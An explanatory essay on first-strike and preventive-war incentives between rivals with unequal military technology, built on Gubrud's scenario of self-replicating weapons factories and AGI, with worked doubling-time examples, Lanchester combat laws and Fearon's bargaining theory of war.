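# First-strike incentives between rivals with unequal military technology

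## What is the problem, and where does it come from?

A first-strike incentive is the gain a state expects from attacking first, compared with waiting or being attacked. Two rivals with unequal military technology can both have one, for opposite reasons. The side that is behind in technology or resources may think its best chance is to arm early and secretly, then use those weapons while it still has more of them than its rival. The dominant power, which has long held the largest arsenal or the technological lead, may see a challenger catching up and decide to fight now rather than later on worse terms.

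Neither motive is new, but very fast arms production would strengthen both, because a short delay in starting a buildup or a modest difference in factory quality could produce a large difference in force before the slower side could respond. Mark Gubrud, a physicist at the University of Maryland, described the most extreme version of the problem in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). He asked whether an armed peace could hold between countries whose weapons factories could copy themselves or run without people, and concluded that it probably could not.

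### Factories that copy themselves

The factories were self-replicating assemblers. An assembler would be a programmable machine, smaller than a living cell, that builds products molecule by molecule. Nobody has built one. Because an assembler could also build another assembler, their number could keep doubling until material or energy ran short. In 1986 Eric Drexler, the engineer who made the idea famous, pictured an assembler as a shrunken factory with conveyor belts inside and arms on the outside "for building replicas of themselves" (quoted in Freitas and Merkle, 2004, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*).

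A large arsenal takes a great deal of money and labour to build. Gubrud thought this expense, more than satisfaction with American leadership, kept other countries from racing the United States in the 1990s. Self-copying factories, Gubrud argued, would remove that expense. A country's military potential would then depend first on its place in the technology race and second on its natural resources, and most countries have enough resources for an arsenal many times larger than any in history. Gubrud doubted that states would leave this capacity unused for long. They might begin cautiously, but their neighbours would notice and respond.

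According to the paper, an assembler might copy itself in as little as fifteen minutes, and within hours the assemblers could multiply until they ran short of matter or energy. They would then build more specialised production machinery, which would make the weapons. The whole buildup might take a day. These figures are for mature systems. Gubrud expected early ones to be slower, use more energy, and need special feedstocks and perhaps vats of fluid. The fifteen-minute figure comes from what was then the usual picture of the technology, and the paper does not derive it.

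Gubrud borrowed two terms from Cold War strategy to describe what happens between two rivals with roughly equal technology and resources. *Arms race stability* means that surging ahead in arms production brings little advantage, because the rival can match any extra effort and a small miscalculation does little harm. *Crisis stability* means that neither side gains much by moving first in a crisis, whether by mobilising, seizing an objective or launching an all-out attack.

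Gubrud argued that self-replicating production all but guarantees an unstable arms race. A side that starts one generation of assemblers late has about half its rival's force, and an advantage of a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack. Each side therefore has a reason to start first, and to start at once if it suspects the other already has. The paper has no model of combat, so its estimate of the advantage needed is a guess, though a reasonable one.

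Gubrud gave a more detailed physical argument for why crisis stability would be lost. Late in such an arms race, both sides' small weapons would fill the oceans and near-Earth space, where they would be mixed together because nobody owns those places. As their numbers grew, the average distance between a weapon and its nearest enemy would shrink, and so would the time needed to hit that enemy. An attacker could send out an encrypted order shortly beforehand and strike everywhere at once. The victim's weapons might fire back automatically, but news of the attack could travel between them no faster than light, and in practice would travel more slowly. The advantage of striking first would therefore grow as the buildup went on. Along land borders, missile flight times would become extremely short but would not approach zero. A country facing massed missiles there would have to either strike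 first or absorb a huge blow in the first minutes.

### When the rivals are unequal

Up to this point the rivals are equals. Gubrud thought exact equality unrealistic "to begin with", and dealt with the unequal case in a passage of four sentences. It names four ways in which the sides would differ:

- One side's assemblers would copy themselves faster.
- One side's computers would be smarter.
- One side's weapons would be more effective.
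- One side would control more territory and resources.

These factors affect the balance in different ways, which the passage doesn't explain. The speed at which assemblers copy themselves determines how quickly a lead in numbers grows. Territory and resources limit the arsenal a side can eventually build. The effectiveness of weapons determines how much a lead in numbers matters, and better computers presumably help with nearly everything, from design to battle planning. A country can be ahead on one factor and behind on another. Suppose a small country has faster assemblers and a large one has far more land and energy. The small country could be well ahead for a while and still end up with the smaller force once both had used up their resources.

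Gubrud described two possible reactions to these inequalities. A side that knew its technology or resources were somewhat inferior might begin its buildup early and in secret to gain a lead. Once its enemies found out, it might feel compelled to use that lead before losing it. Secrecy creates a window, a limited period in which a side holds an advantage it expects to lose, and the window starts to close when the buildup is discovered. An old superpower with a large standing arsenal might also feel compelled to attack if it saw a competitor catching up quickly.

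The weak attacker and the strong one both believe they are ahead in usable weapons when they strike, and both strike because they expect to lose that lead. The small country in the example above would be in that position shortly after its rival discovered the secret programme, and a superpower would be in it for as long as the challenger was still catching up.

Gubrud's argument depends partly on the inferior side knowing that it is inferior, an assumption he passes over quickly. Yet in the same paper he predicts arsenals that are secret, untested and in some cases "virtual", existing only as designs that a factory could quickly turn into weapons. A government in that world might well be unsure whether it was ahead or behind. That uncertainty could lead it to hold back or to arm just in case.

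Gubrud also gave reasons to doubt that anyone would gain a decisive lead and use it. Getting to assemblers a few years early would be very expensive, while following would be cheaper, so laggards might not be far behind. Leaders might lack the nerve to attack a country with a large nuclear arsenal. Decision-makers in a democracy would probably recoil from an unprovoked war even against a big power without nuclear weapons. Gubrud called a large one-sided advantage implausible but argued that the fear of one would be enough to start the race. This position is coherent, but it means the argument that a race would start rests more on governments' fears about each other than on any gap likely to exist.

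### Preemptive and preventive

A state makes a *preemptive attack* because it believes its enemy is about to attack. It makes a *preventive attack* to stop a rival from becoming stronger, even though the rival is not about to attack. A preemptive attack is based on signs of what the enemy is doing now, while a preventive attack is based on a forecast about the coming months or years. That forecast may be wrong, and a state considering a preventive attack usually has time to try something else first.

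Gubrud uses "preempt" and related words for three things. He writes that a state initiates its buildup "preemptively" when it starts building weapons before its rivals do, even though no attack has taken place. He uses the word in its strict sense when a country strikes across a border to avoid being struck first. He also calls the old superpower's strike on the fast challenger a "preemptive attack", but that attack is preventive, because the superpower fears the challenger's future strength.

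A strike by the trailing side after its rivals discover its secret buildup is harder to classify. It is mostly preventive, because the trailing side wants to act before it loses its lead. It becomes preemptive if the discovery convinces the trailing side that its rivals are about to attack the new factories. Its leaders could fear both losing the lead and being attacked.

### Other writers on molecular manufacturing and war

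The worry predates Gubrud's paper. In *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of the 1991 book *Unbounding the Future*, Drexler, Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit imagined a race in which Japan leads, Europe follows and the United States trails. The three are allies and none is particularly hostile, but commercial rivalry makes each keep its methods secret, and the secrecy carries over into military research. Strategists who simulate nanotechnology wars are alarmed because they keep finding ways for the most advanced power to make a "safe, preemptive move" against all its opponents, and defences would come too late. The scenario ends before it is clear whether negotiations or weapons development will finish first. The feared attacker is the technological leader, which would strike while it was still ahead and would not need to be hostile to have a reason to do so.

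Admiral David Jeremiah, a former vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a nanotechnology conference in 1995 that molecular manufacturing had more potential than nuclear weapons to change the balance of power. Petersen and Egan cite that talk in *Small Security*, a 2002 paper from the US National Defense University, and then quote Gubrud at length. They take up his conclusion that deterrence will become obsolete but do not discuss his four sentences on unequal rivals.

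A state can track a rival's nuclear programme because such a programme needs large research and industrial efforts. Mike Treder, a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a think tank, argued in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005) that molecular manufacturing would make it nearly impossible to know how much war-making capacity a neighbour might have in the near future. He acknowledged that this uncertainty could encourage caution, but thought it could also increase the temptation to make "preemptive strikes to prevent proliferation" (strictly, preventive strikes). He added that countries able to make everything at home would trade less and so lose a reason to stay on good terms, a point Gubrud had also made.

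Thomas Vandermolen, a US Navy officer, expected a slower race than Gubrud did. In *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security* (2006), he estimated that a buildup would take weeks or months and produce a force large and good enough to overwhelm any enemy without the technology. He also repeated a remark that a disruptive technology gives little or no advantage to the leader of the previous technological wave. If that is right, a long-standing superpower would start with little or no lead and could lose its position. Vandermolen conceded in a note that rapid arms races might stabilize some rivalries if both sides built only conventional weapons and had matching stockpiles, but he called it naive to count on this.

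In an interview with the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Treder's fellow co-founder Chris Phoenix raised another possibility. He suggested that one nation might want to use force to stop another from acquiring advanced molecular manufacturing at all, which would mean attacking before the rival had built any new weapons.

### Could anyone build an assembler?

Scientists do not agree on whether atomically precise manufacturing is feasible. Open Philanthropy reviewed the question around 2015 and found no generally accepted proof or refutation. The US National Academy of Sciences had examined Drexler's calculations and identified no specific technical flaw, but did not consider them a reliable basis for predicting what such systems could do. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy, was dismissive and reported no evidence for such machines in the scientific literature. The chemist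 and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley attacked the idea in a published exchange with Drexler. None of the five specialists Open Philanthropy interviewed called that exchange conclusive. They generally found some form of the technology plausible in principle, but disagreed about which forms and how soon they might arrive.

The dispute hurt the field. In a later addition to *Engines of Creation*, Drexler complains that a public misconception about replicating assemblers made molecular manufacturing a taboo subject in the United States for a decade.

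By then Drexler had moved away from free-floating assemblers. In a 2004 paper quoted by Freitas and Merkle, he and Phoenix proposed nanofactories instead, fixed installations whose tiny machines cannot move about or live off the environment. They thought military competition was a more serious danger than runaway replicators, since weapons would be easier to build and more likely to attract funding. The change of design barely weakens Gubrud's argument, which depends only on a production base that can make more of itself. Drexler estimated, in a figure listed by Open Philanthropy, that production systems of this general kind could double themselves in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours).

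Laboratories are still far from that. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) is about building carbon structures on a silicon surface with a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose very fine tip can work on single atoms. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States that manipulates individual molecules. The system took more than 25 hours to move molecules one by one into a structure with electronic properties chosen in advance, according to *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule* (Adrien, 2026). That is about a hundred times as long as Gubrud's replication cycle, and the resulting material cannot build anything.

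### Artificial intelligence without assemblers

The paper also has a section on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Gubrud wrote might lead to essentially the same dilemmas even if assemblers proved unworkable. By AGI he meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can do essentially any industrial or military job that now needs human intelligence. The term was hardly in use then. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who later helped make it standard, acknowledges in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that Gubrud had used it earlier.

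The reason is again labour, which in Gubrud's view sets the scale of arms production and military operations more than materials or machines do. Even workers who believe the enemy is evil get tired, make mistakes and go home to rest, and they sometimes refuse to take part in a senseless war or a futile arms race. A computer that could replace them would not need twenty years of education, and a factory could make as many copies as its capacity allowed. With enough of these machines in mines, factories and command posts, a government would have a war machine that obeys its orders without delay or resistance.

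Like the assemblers, a fully automated production system is, Gubrud noted, "by definition potentially self-replicating". The word "potentially" matters because an arms plant that runs without workers still needs chips, machine tools and refined metals from elsewhere, and it can double itself only if their production runs without workers too. Gubrud accepted that the cycle would probably be much slower than with assemblers. A side that started one generation late would still have about half the other's force, but a generation might last months or years, which would give the late starter longer to notice and respond. The argument about weapons crowded together in the sea and in orbit applies less well, because it relied on assemblers making miniature weapons in enormous numbers.

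Gubrud's worst case was that assemblers would arrive together with advanced AI or after it, when the step from breakthrough to full deployment could be too quick for anyone to control. AI has come first, and mainstream security scholars have now taken up the question about rivals. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the American research organisation RAND, addresses it. The contributors include James Fearon, a political scientist best known for a theory of why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off.

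## How long does a head start last?

Self-replicating production grows by doubling, which is why Gubrud counted delays in generations. With a doubling time of T, a side that starts with one unit has 2^(t/T) units after time t. The formula is common in biology and engineering. *Fundamental Scaling Relationships in Additive Manufacturing* (2023), for example, takes it from work on bacterial colonies and applies it to self-replicating assemblers.

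Suppose two rivals have the same doubling time T, but one has a head start h. When the late side has been building for a time t, it has 2^(t/T) units and the early side has 2^((t+h)/T). The ratio between them is 2^(h/T), which doesn't depend on t, so it stays the same for as long as both sides keep doubling. A delay of one doubling time, which is Gubrud's lost generation, leaves the late side outnumbered two to one, and a delay of ten leaves it outnumbered about a thousand to one. To close the gap, the late side needs faster factories, more of them at the start, or better weapons.

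The effect of a delay therefore depends on its length relative to the doubling time. Starting an hour late means facing 16 times as many weapons if production doubles every 15 minutes, but makes almost no difference if it doubles once a year.

### When the slower side starts first

A head start is temporary if the other side's production doubles faster. Suppose the trailing side's production doubles every 20 minutes and the stronger side's every 15. Each side starts with one unit, but the trailing side secretly starts two hours earlier. For simplicity, every unit is both a weapon and a machine that can copy itself.

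The trailing side doubles three times an hour, so after two hours it has doubled six times and leads 64 to 1 when the stronger side begins. The stronger side doubles four times an hour, so the lead then halves every hour. The ratio t minutes after the stronger side begins is 2^(6 - t/60). It falls to 4 to 1 after four hours, and the two sides are even after six.

The trailing side's ratio is best when its force is smallest. At 64 to 1 it has 64 weapons, far too few to defeat a country. Four hours later it has 262,144 weapons against 65,536, but its numerical lead is only 4 to 1. A government choosing when to strike would have to weigh the falling ratio against its growing force, and its best moment is probably somewhere in the middle of the window. Real factories would complicate the choice further, because making weapons uses capacity that could otherwise build more factories.

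If the trailing side doubles in time T1 and the faster side in T2, the rivals are even after h × T2 / (T1 - T2). In the example, each minute of secrecy gives three minutes of lead. Secrecy helps a country that is slightly behind far more than one that is badly outclassed. If the stronger side needed 19 minutes to double, each minute of secrecy would give 19 minutes of lead. If it needed 10, each minute would give only one.

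How long the secret lasts also matters a great deal. If the stronger side finds out after 30 minutes, the trailing side has had one and a half doublings, so its lead starts at 2.8 to 1 and is gone in 90 minutes. A trailing side that thought it needed 4 to 1 for a successful attack would never have reached that ratio.

Assuming that each side starts with one unit favors the weaker side. If the stronger side's laboratories already had 64 working machines on the day it found out, the two sides would be level immediately, and the stronger side would then pull ahead.

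### Resource ceilings

Each side stops doubling when it runs short of matter, energy or land. Suppose the trailing side can support 2^20 units (about a million) and the stronger side 2^22 (about four million). The trailing side reaches its limit 4 hours and 40 minutes after the stronger side starts. The stronger side catches up at five hours, an hour sooner than it would have without limits, and from five and a half hours on it keeps a 4 to 1 lead.

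| Hours after the stronger side starts | Trailing side, no ceiling | Stronger side, no ceiling | Ratio, no ceilings | Ratio with ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 1 | 64 to 1 | 64 to 1 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 256 | 16 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 4 | 262,144 | 65,536 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 5 | 2.1 million | 1.0 million | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 5.5 | 5.9 million | 4.2 million | 1.4 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| 6 | 16.8 million | 16.8 million | 1 to 1 | 1 to 4 |

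Without ceilings, the trailing side is briefly level and then slowly falls behind. With ceilings, it goes from a 4 to 1 lead to a 4 to 1 deficit in an hour and a half. The ceilings make waiting much more harmful to the trailing side, and a government that could calculate this would feel pressure to strike well before the fifth hour.

Secrecy also has limits. The stronger side needs five hours to build a million units, however long its rival has been hiding. Once the trailing side has had 100 minutes of secrecy, more secrecy raises the ratio but no longer lengthens the lead.

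Both ceilings could rise. Gubrud expected the race to continue after the rivals had used up their own materials, with each side improving its force and trying to take more matter from the oceans and from space. A trailing side with a low ceiling has more reason to seek this extra matter early.

### If the stronger side already has an arsenal

The old superpower in *Nanotechnology and International Security* starts with a standing arsenal. If it has 1,000 weapons, each as good as a new one, a rival starting from one unit needs almost ten doublings, about 200 minutes, to match them. The superpower's window to act is those 200 minutes, but it can use only the part that remains when it learns of the buildup.

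If the stronger side learns of the buildup after two hours, as before, it has 1,000 weapons against 64. It can attack at odds of almost 16 to 1 or start its own buildup. If it builds, its advantage lasts about 80 minutes. The trailing side then moves ahead, and its lead peaks at about 6.5 to 1 roughly three hours after discovery, when the stronger side's new production has begun to outweigh its old stock. By the sixth hour the two sides are even again.

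The dominant power thus has a motive for preventive attack in the first 80 minutes, and the trailing side has one for several hours afterwards. Each side can foresee the other's motive. A large arsenal shrinks the trailing side's best lead from 64:1 to 6.5:1, which should make an attack by that side less attractive, but it does so by giving the dominant power an opportunity to attack that it didn't have before.

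### Minutes, days or months

These formulas work for any unit of time. If the doubling times are 20 and 15 days, a buildup hidden for 120 days gives the same 64 to 1 lead, which lasts 360 days. If they are 20 and 15 months, the trailing side has to hide its buildup for ten years to gain that lead, which then lasts thirty years.

The longer doubling times are closer to what existing industry can do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that robots building robots might double their numbers in months. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reports that Ukraine produced about 2.2 million drones in 2024 and cites forecasts of more than 4.5 million for 2025. That would be a doubling in about a year by a country fighting for survival, using human workers and ordinary factories rather than self-copying machinery. At that pace, a 64 to 1 lead would take six years of undetected growth.

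Growth may also slow as the product becomes more complicated. *Fundamental Scaling Relationships* compares the doubling times of a bacterium (30 minutes), a mammalian tumour (17 hours) and bamboo (about 300 hours). Complex organisms grow far below the exponential limit because they have to organise themselves and lay down structural material that does not reproduce, and an arms industry has to do a lot of both.

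The time that people need does not scale with the doubling time. Suppose a rival's intelligence services take 30 days to notice a new factory and convince their government that it is dangerous. If the factory doubles every 20 days, the lead at discovery is 2.8 to 1, and it disappears over the next 90 days. If the factory doubles every 20 months, the same delay gives a lead of less than 4 per cent. If it doubles every 20 minutes, the trailing side will have reached its ceiling on the first day and been there for a month by the time of discovery.

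Diplomacy also moves at human speed. A lead that lasts a year leaves time for inspections, protests, sanctions, threats and offers. A six-hour lead barely leaves time for a cabinet to meet, and any attack in that time would have to be planned beforehand. Slower growth is safer on the whole, mainly because delays in noticing and responding do much less harm. But a slow race also gives the side that is ahead in weapons months to plan an attack, and it will be tempted to use them for as long as its lead lasts.

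### Better weapons against more weapons

The number of weapons on each side is a poor guide to fighting strength if one side's weapons are much better. The usual way to weigh numbers against quality goes back to Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who worked it out in October 1914 and reprinted it in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916).

Let two forces have A and B units, and let each of their units destroy a and b enemy units, respectively, in a given time. If every unit can aim at any enemy, A falls at the rate bB and B falls at the rate aA. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) shows that aA² - bB² then stays constant throughout the battle, so if it is positive at the start, only B can be wiped out. This result is called the *square law* because a force's fighting strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units.

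Lanchester calculated that 250 machine-gunners could replace 1,000 riflemen if each machine-gunner did the damage of 16 riflemen. The enemy aims at each machine-gunner the fire that it would have spread over four riflemen, so he survives a quarter as long. Because he does damage at 16 times a rifleman's rate, he still does the work of four riflemen in that time. In the worked example, a 16-fold advantage in effectiveness for the stronger side therefore matches the trailing side's 4 to 1 lead after four hours.

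The arithmetic changes if units fire into an area because they cannot aim at individual enemies. More targets in the area then mean more hits, so each side's losses depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's. The quantity aA - bB stays constant, and strength is effectiveness multiplied by numbers. Under this *linear law*, a 4-fold advantage in effectiveness is enough to offset the 4 to 1 lead.

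In either case, better weapons shorten the trailing side's window. A stronger side whose weapons are 16 times as effective (or 4 times, under the linear law) reaches equal strength after four hours, two hours before it reaches equal numbers. This gain is useful but small for such a large technical advantage. Under the square law, weapons 16 times as good are worth two doublings in numbers, which the stronger side's factories can achieve in half an hour, so better weapons help less as production gets faster.

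The two sides would want to fight in different ways. Lanchester imagined 100 machine-gunners, each worth 16 riflemen, against 1,200 riflemen. At long range, with both sides firing into an area, the machine-gunners win because 100 times 16 is more than 1,200. If the riflemen rush to close range and lose half their men on the way, the remaining 600 can pick out individual targets, and under the square law they have more than twice the machine-gunners' strength. A trailing side with many cheap weapons has the same reason to get close and force a general battle. But MacKay adds that when a small, very effective force meets an enormous one, the small force always has targets while the large one struggles to use all its numbers. At least the early part of the battle then follows the linear law, which favours the better-armed side.

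Surprise can matter as much as either. By Lanchester's figures, a force of 1,000 that catches an equal force one half at a time destroys all of it and loses only 293. An attacker who chooses when to strike may be able to arrange this without a larger force.

*Geek of the week*, an article on the Australian defence policy site The Strategist, describes a RAND simulation of an air war over Taiwan. American and Taiwanese aircraft had an average advantage of 4.7 to 1 in effectiveness, but China won many of the runs. China flew about 3.7 times as many sorties as its opponents on the first day, largely because it struck first, firing missiles at their air bases. Under Lanchester's square law, that lead in numbers counts for nearly 14 to 1, which more than offsets the 4.7 to 1 disadvantage in effectiveness.

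### How well do Lanchester's laws fit real battles?

The Lanchester equations fit historical battles badly. Their best-known success is Iwo Jima, the Pacific island that American forces took from Japan in 1945. According to *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (Fain, 1977), an early study found that calculated American casualties there matched actual casualties reasonably well. Fain then examined 60 engagements from the Italian campaigns of 1943 and 1944, most of them lasting two or three days. She expected these short fights to suit the equations better than long battles with many pauses.

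Fain followed the method of Daniel Willard's earlier study of land battles between 1618 and 1905. Both fitted an exponent that should be 0 if the square law holds, 1 if the linear law holds, and something in between if a battle mixes the two kinds of fighting. Willard's values ran from -0.27 to -0.87, and Fain got -0.59. Taken literally, a negative exponent means that troops become deadlier as they lose men. The ratio of forces did not predict the winner well in either collection.

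Fain got a sensible exponent, 0.47, when she replaced headcounts with a measure of combat power that included terrain, defensive posture, mobility and sometimes morale and leadership. She admitted that this stretched Lanchester's idea. Posture mattered a great deal, since defenders of fortified positions killed at almost three times the attackers' rate.

Later work with better data has given Lanchester's laws little support. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) found that neither law fitted the German offensive of 1944–45. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) added daily records from the 1943 Battle of Kursk and found that no basic law fitted well or consistently beat the others. In *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025), the square law predicted losses at Kursk less accurately than a simple average, although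 in one of three tests it did about as well on Iwo Jima as the paper's own model.

Lanchester expected his law to apply to air combat, where there are no trenches. *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain* (Johnson and MacKay, 2011) fitted the daily losses from August to October 1940. British losses rose slightly faster than the number of German sorties, roughly as the square law suggests. But German losses also rose with the number of German sorties, and the best fit does not include the number of British sorties.

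MacKay thinks the poor record is partly a problem of data, because the equations describe continuous slaughter without tactics, whereas well-documented battles tend to be strings of small engagements. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) puts more weight on chance, which makes any particular battle diverge from the calculated one. Fain concluded that tactics matter. That agrees with the political scientist Stephen Biddle, whose 2004 book *Military Power*, according to the Dupuy Institute, treats how armies use their forces as a separate explanation of victory alongside numbers and technology.

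None of these battles involved machines fighting machines in open water or in orbit, where cover is scarce and weapons could be nearly identical. The square law might be more accurate there. Given the record, it is still a poor basis for deciding to start a war, especially if the decision depends on the difference between 4 to 1 and 3 to 1, although the choice of law hardly matters at 64 to 1.

### What better computers change

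Inequality in computing is the hardest of Gubrud's four inequalities to confine to a single term, because a lead in AI could change every number in the example.

The stronger side could speed up production. If better control of its factories cut its doubling time from 15 minutes to 12, the trailing side's lead would last three hours instead of six. Discovering the secret after 30 minutes instead of two hours would cut the trailing side's initial lead from 64:1 to 2.8:1. Designs that use less material would raise the resource ceiling. Better targeting would make each weapon more effective, but under the square law, doubling accuracy is worth only half a doubling in numbers. In this example, faster production and earlier detection help the stronger side more than better targeting does.

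Better computers might also improve the factories during the race, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that when economic growth speeds up in this way, the leading country can pull further and further ahead, whereas countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes.

A head start can grow rapidly if each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose two equal rivals each take 20 minutes over their first doubling, each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, and one rival starts 20 minutes late. The early side leads 2 to 1 after its first doubling, as before, but about 5 to 1 after its tenth and about 52 to 1 after its twentieth. The lead keeps growing by itself until a side reaches its ceiling, so the late side may conclude that it has to act almost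 immediately or not at all.

### What more territory changes

Land raises the ceiling but does nothing for speed at the beginning, since one factory doubles as fast in Luxembourg as in Russia.

Land also provides distance and places to hide. An attacker takes longer to reach targets deep inside a large country, which gives the defender more warning. In MacKay's version of the linear law, the strength of a force that fires without aiming is inversely proportional to the area over which its enemy has spread out. If the stronger side has four times the land, with four times the ceiling and four times the area to disperse in, it can eventually build four times as many weapons, and unaimed fire against them is only a quarter as effective. Lanchester also excluded concealed and dug-in forces from his claim that a small force is helpless against an enormous one.

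Dispersing weapons makes them slower to gather, and an attacker who learns where they are may be able to destroy them in groups. But a large country gains little from its size if it keeps its weapons at a few known bases.

### Can a lead in numbers disarm the rival?

The example assumes that doubling times are constant and known to both sides, that factories need nothing from outside, and that each side has tested weapon designs ready to build. Relaxing any of these assumptions changes how long the lead lasts. The incentive to use the lead depends on another assumption, that at some ratio one side can destroy the other's weapons before they do unacceptable damage.

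Missile combat shows how such a threshold could arise. Missiles arrive in bursts, so Lanchester's equations, which assume steady attrition, describe them poorly. Jeffrey Cares, a US Navy lieutenant, drew up laws of salvo warfare for this case (U.S. Naval Institute, 1991). In his laws, damage is proportional to the firepower that gets past the defender, divided by the amount the target can absorb.

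Suppose each weapon fires one missile, each defending weapon can shoot down one, and one hit is enough to destroy it. An attacker with a 2 to 1 advantage then destroys all the defender's weapons before they fire. If each defending weapon can stop three missiles, the attacker needs 4 to 1, and if it can stop seven, 8 to 1. In the worked example without ceilings, the trailing side would keep a 2 to 1 lead for five hours, 4 to 1 for four hours and 8 to 1 for three. Gubrud's guess that a few to one might be enough is plausible under these assumptions, but it depends on how good the defences are, which nobody knows for weapons that do not exist.

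All of this assumes that the attacker can find its targets. If it can locate only nine in ten, a tenth survive however many missiles it fires. Four hours into the example, that would leave the stronger side with about 6,500 weapons, which could copy themselves back to 65,000 in 50 minutes unless the attacker kept hunting them or took the territory. Fast replication makes it easier to build a force for a first strike, but also makes the victim much harder to disarm. The attacker would need to do even better against a country with nuclear weapons, since a few surviving warheads could destroy the attacker's cities whatever the ratio of other weapons.

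## Why might unequal rivals fail to reach a bargain?

A temporary military lead does not by itself explain a war. Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so both would do better to agree beforehand on the settlement the war is likely to produce. A weak country could give a strong one roughly what the strong one expects to win. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) called the fact that wars happen despite their costs the central puzzle about war, and asked what prevents rational governments from finding such a deal.

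Suppose two players must divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

Inequality changes which splits both sides prefer to war, but there are always some that they do. Suppose two players are dividing $100, war would cost each of them $20, and one has an 80 per cent chance of winning. War is then worth $60 to the stronger player and nothing to the weaker one, so both would do better with any split that gives the stronger player between $60 and $100. In general, if side A wins with probability p, and war costs the two sides cA and cB as shares of what is at stake, both prefer peace when A's share lies between p - cA and p + cB. The width of this range is the combined cost of war, cA + cB, so it does not depend on how unequal the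 two sides are.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that rivals don't need to be able to divide a prize to bargain over it. Two states that both want an indivisible prize could draw lots for it, with the same odds that war would give them and none of the destruction. The bargain could still fail because the loser might refuse to hand over the prize.

Fearon found two main reasons why bargains fail. The first is that governments may know things about their own strength that their rivals don't, and have reasons to lie about them. A state with a secret arsenal, for instance, can hardly prove its strength without giving away the secret. The second is a *commitment problem*, in which a state cannot bind itself not to exploit its strength later. This can lead to war even if both sides know exactly how strong they are. Gubrud's argument is closer to this second reason, because in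 it states attack over what they expect to happen next.

### When striking first improves the odds

Suppose A wins with probability 0.7 if it attacks first and 0.3 if B does, and that each side loses 0.15 of the value of what is at stake by fighting. A can expect 0.7 - 0.15 = 0.55 from attacking first, so it will keep the peace only if it already has at least that share. B can also expect 0.55 from attacking first. Together they would need 1.10, which is more than the whole, so no division keeps both sides from attacking.

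Under Fearon's rule, no deal holds if striking first, rather than being struck first, raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Here the difference is 0.4 and the combined costs are 0.3, so no deal holds. If war cost each side 0.25, each would need only 0.45 of what is in dispute, and an even split would hold.

The same rule applies to unequal rivals. Suppose the trailing side wins half the time if it strikes first and a tenth of the time if its rival does. It needs a share of 0.35 to keep the peace. The stronger side, which wins nine times in ten by striking first, needs 0.75. The two shares again add up to 1.1, which is more than there is to divide.

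Both sides would prefer many possible settlements to a war, but neither can trust the other to keep to one. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot punish the one who shot him.

Fearon doubted that this problem often causes war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 had extreme views about the advantage of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. Fearon thought it more likely that first-strike advantages leave less room for a deal and so make other disputes harder to settle. His argument is less reassuring in Gubrud's arms race, where the advantage of striking first grows as the weapons multiply and crowd together. An agreement that held at the beginning could become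 impossible to keep after a few doublings, even if neither side's aims had changed.

### When the balance is about to change

A bargain can also fail because one side expects to be weaker soon. In a simple version of Fearon's model, two sides divide a benefit worth 1 in every period. The declining side would win a war now with probability p, but only with probability q from the next period on. The winner of a war takes the whole benefit permanently. Fighting lowers the declining side's payoff by c in every period from then on, and a benefit in the next period is worth d times the same benefit now. The rising side makes the offers.

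Let each period be a year, with d = 0.9, c = 0.2 and p = 0.6. If the declining side fights now, it can expect 0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4 a year, which is worth 4 in total. Suppose its chance of winning is about to fall to 0.4. War next year would be worth only 0.2 a year to it, so the rising side will then offer it only 0.2 a year. Even if the rising side offers it the whole benefit of 1 this year, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the declining side fights.

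If the declining side's chance of winning were going to fall only to 0.55, waiting could be worth as much as 4.15 to it, and there would be no war. When q is at least c, the declining side fights if p - dq is greater than (1 - d)(1 + c). With these numbers, the right-hand side is 0.12, and the left-hand side is 0.24 if q is 0.4 and 0.105 if q is 0.55. If q is below c, a war next year would have negative value for the declining side, so the rising side would not need to offer it anything then. The declining side therefore fights now if p - c is greater than 1 - d.

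An even split for ever would be worth 5 to the declining side, which expects only 4 from war. The rising side would also gain, because war now is worth only 2 to it if war costs it as much as it costs the declining side. But both sides know when they make the deal that the rising side could demand 0.8 a year later and get it.

The declining side may strike first even if it expects no attack, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept", in Fearon's words, after its rival has grown stronger. It may have this fear even if the rising side is neither hostile nor greedy, since almost any government would use a better bargaining position once it had one.

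### Who makes the offers

Powell's general condition for war is that the power shift in a single period is larger than the surplus the two sides save by not fighting. The example above does not meet this condition. War is worth 2 to the rising side now and will be worth 4 next year, which is 3.6 in today's terms, so the shift is 1.6. The stream of benefits is worth 10, and the two sides could get a combined 6 by fighting, so the surplus is 4.

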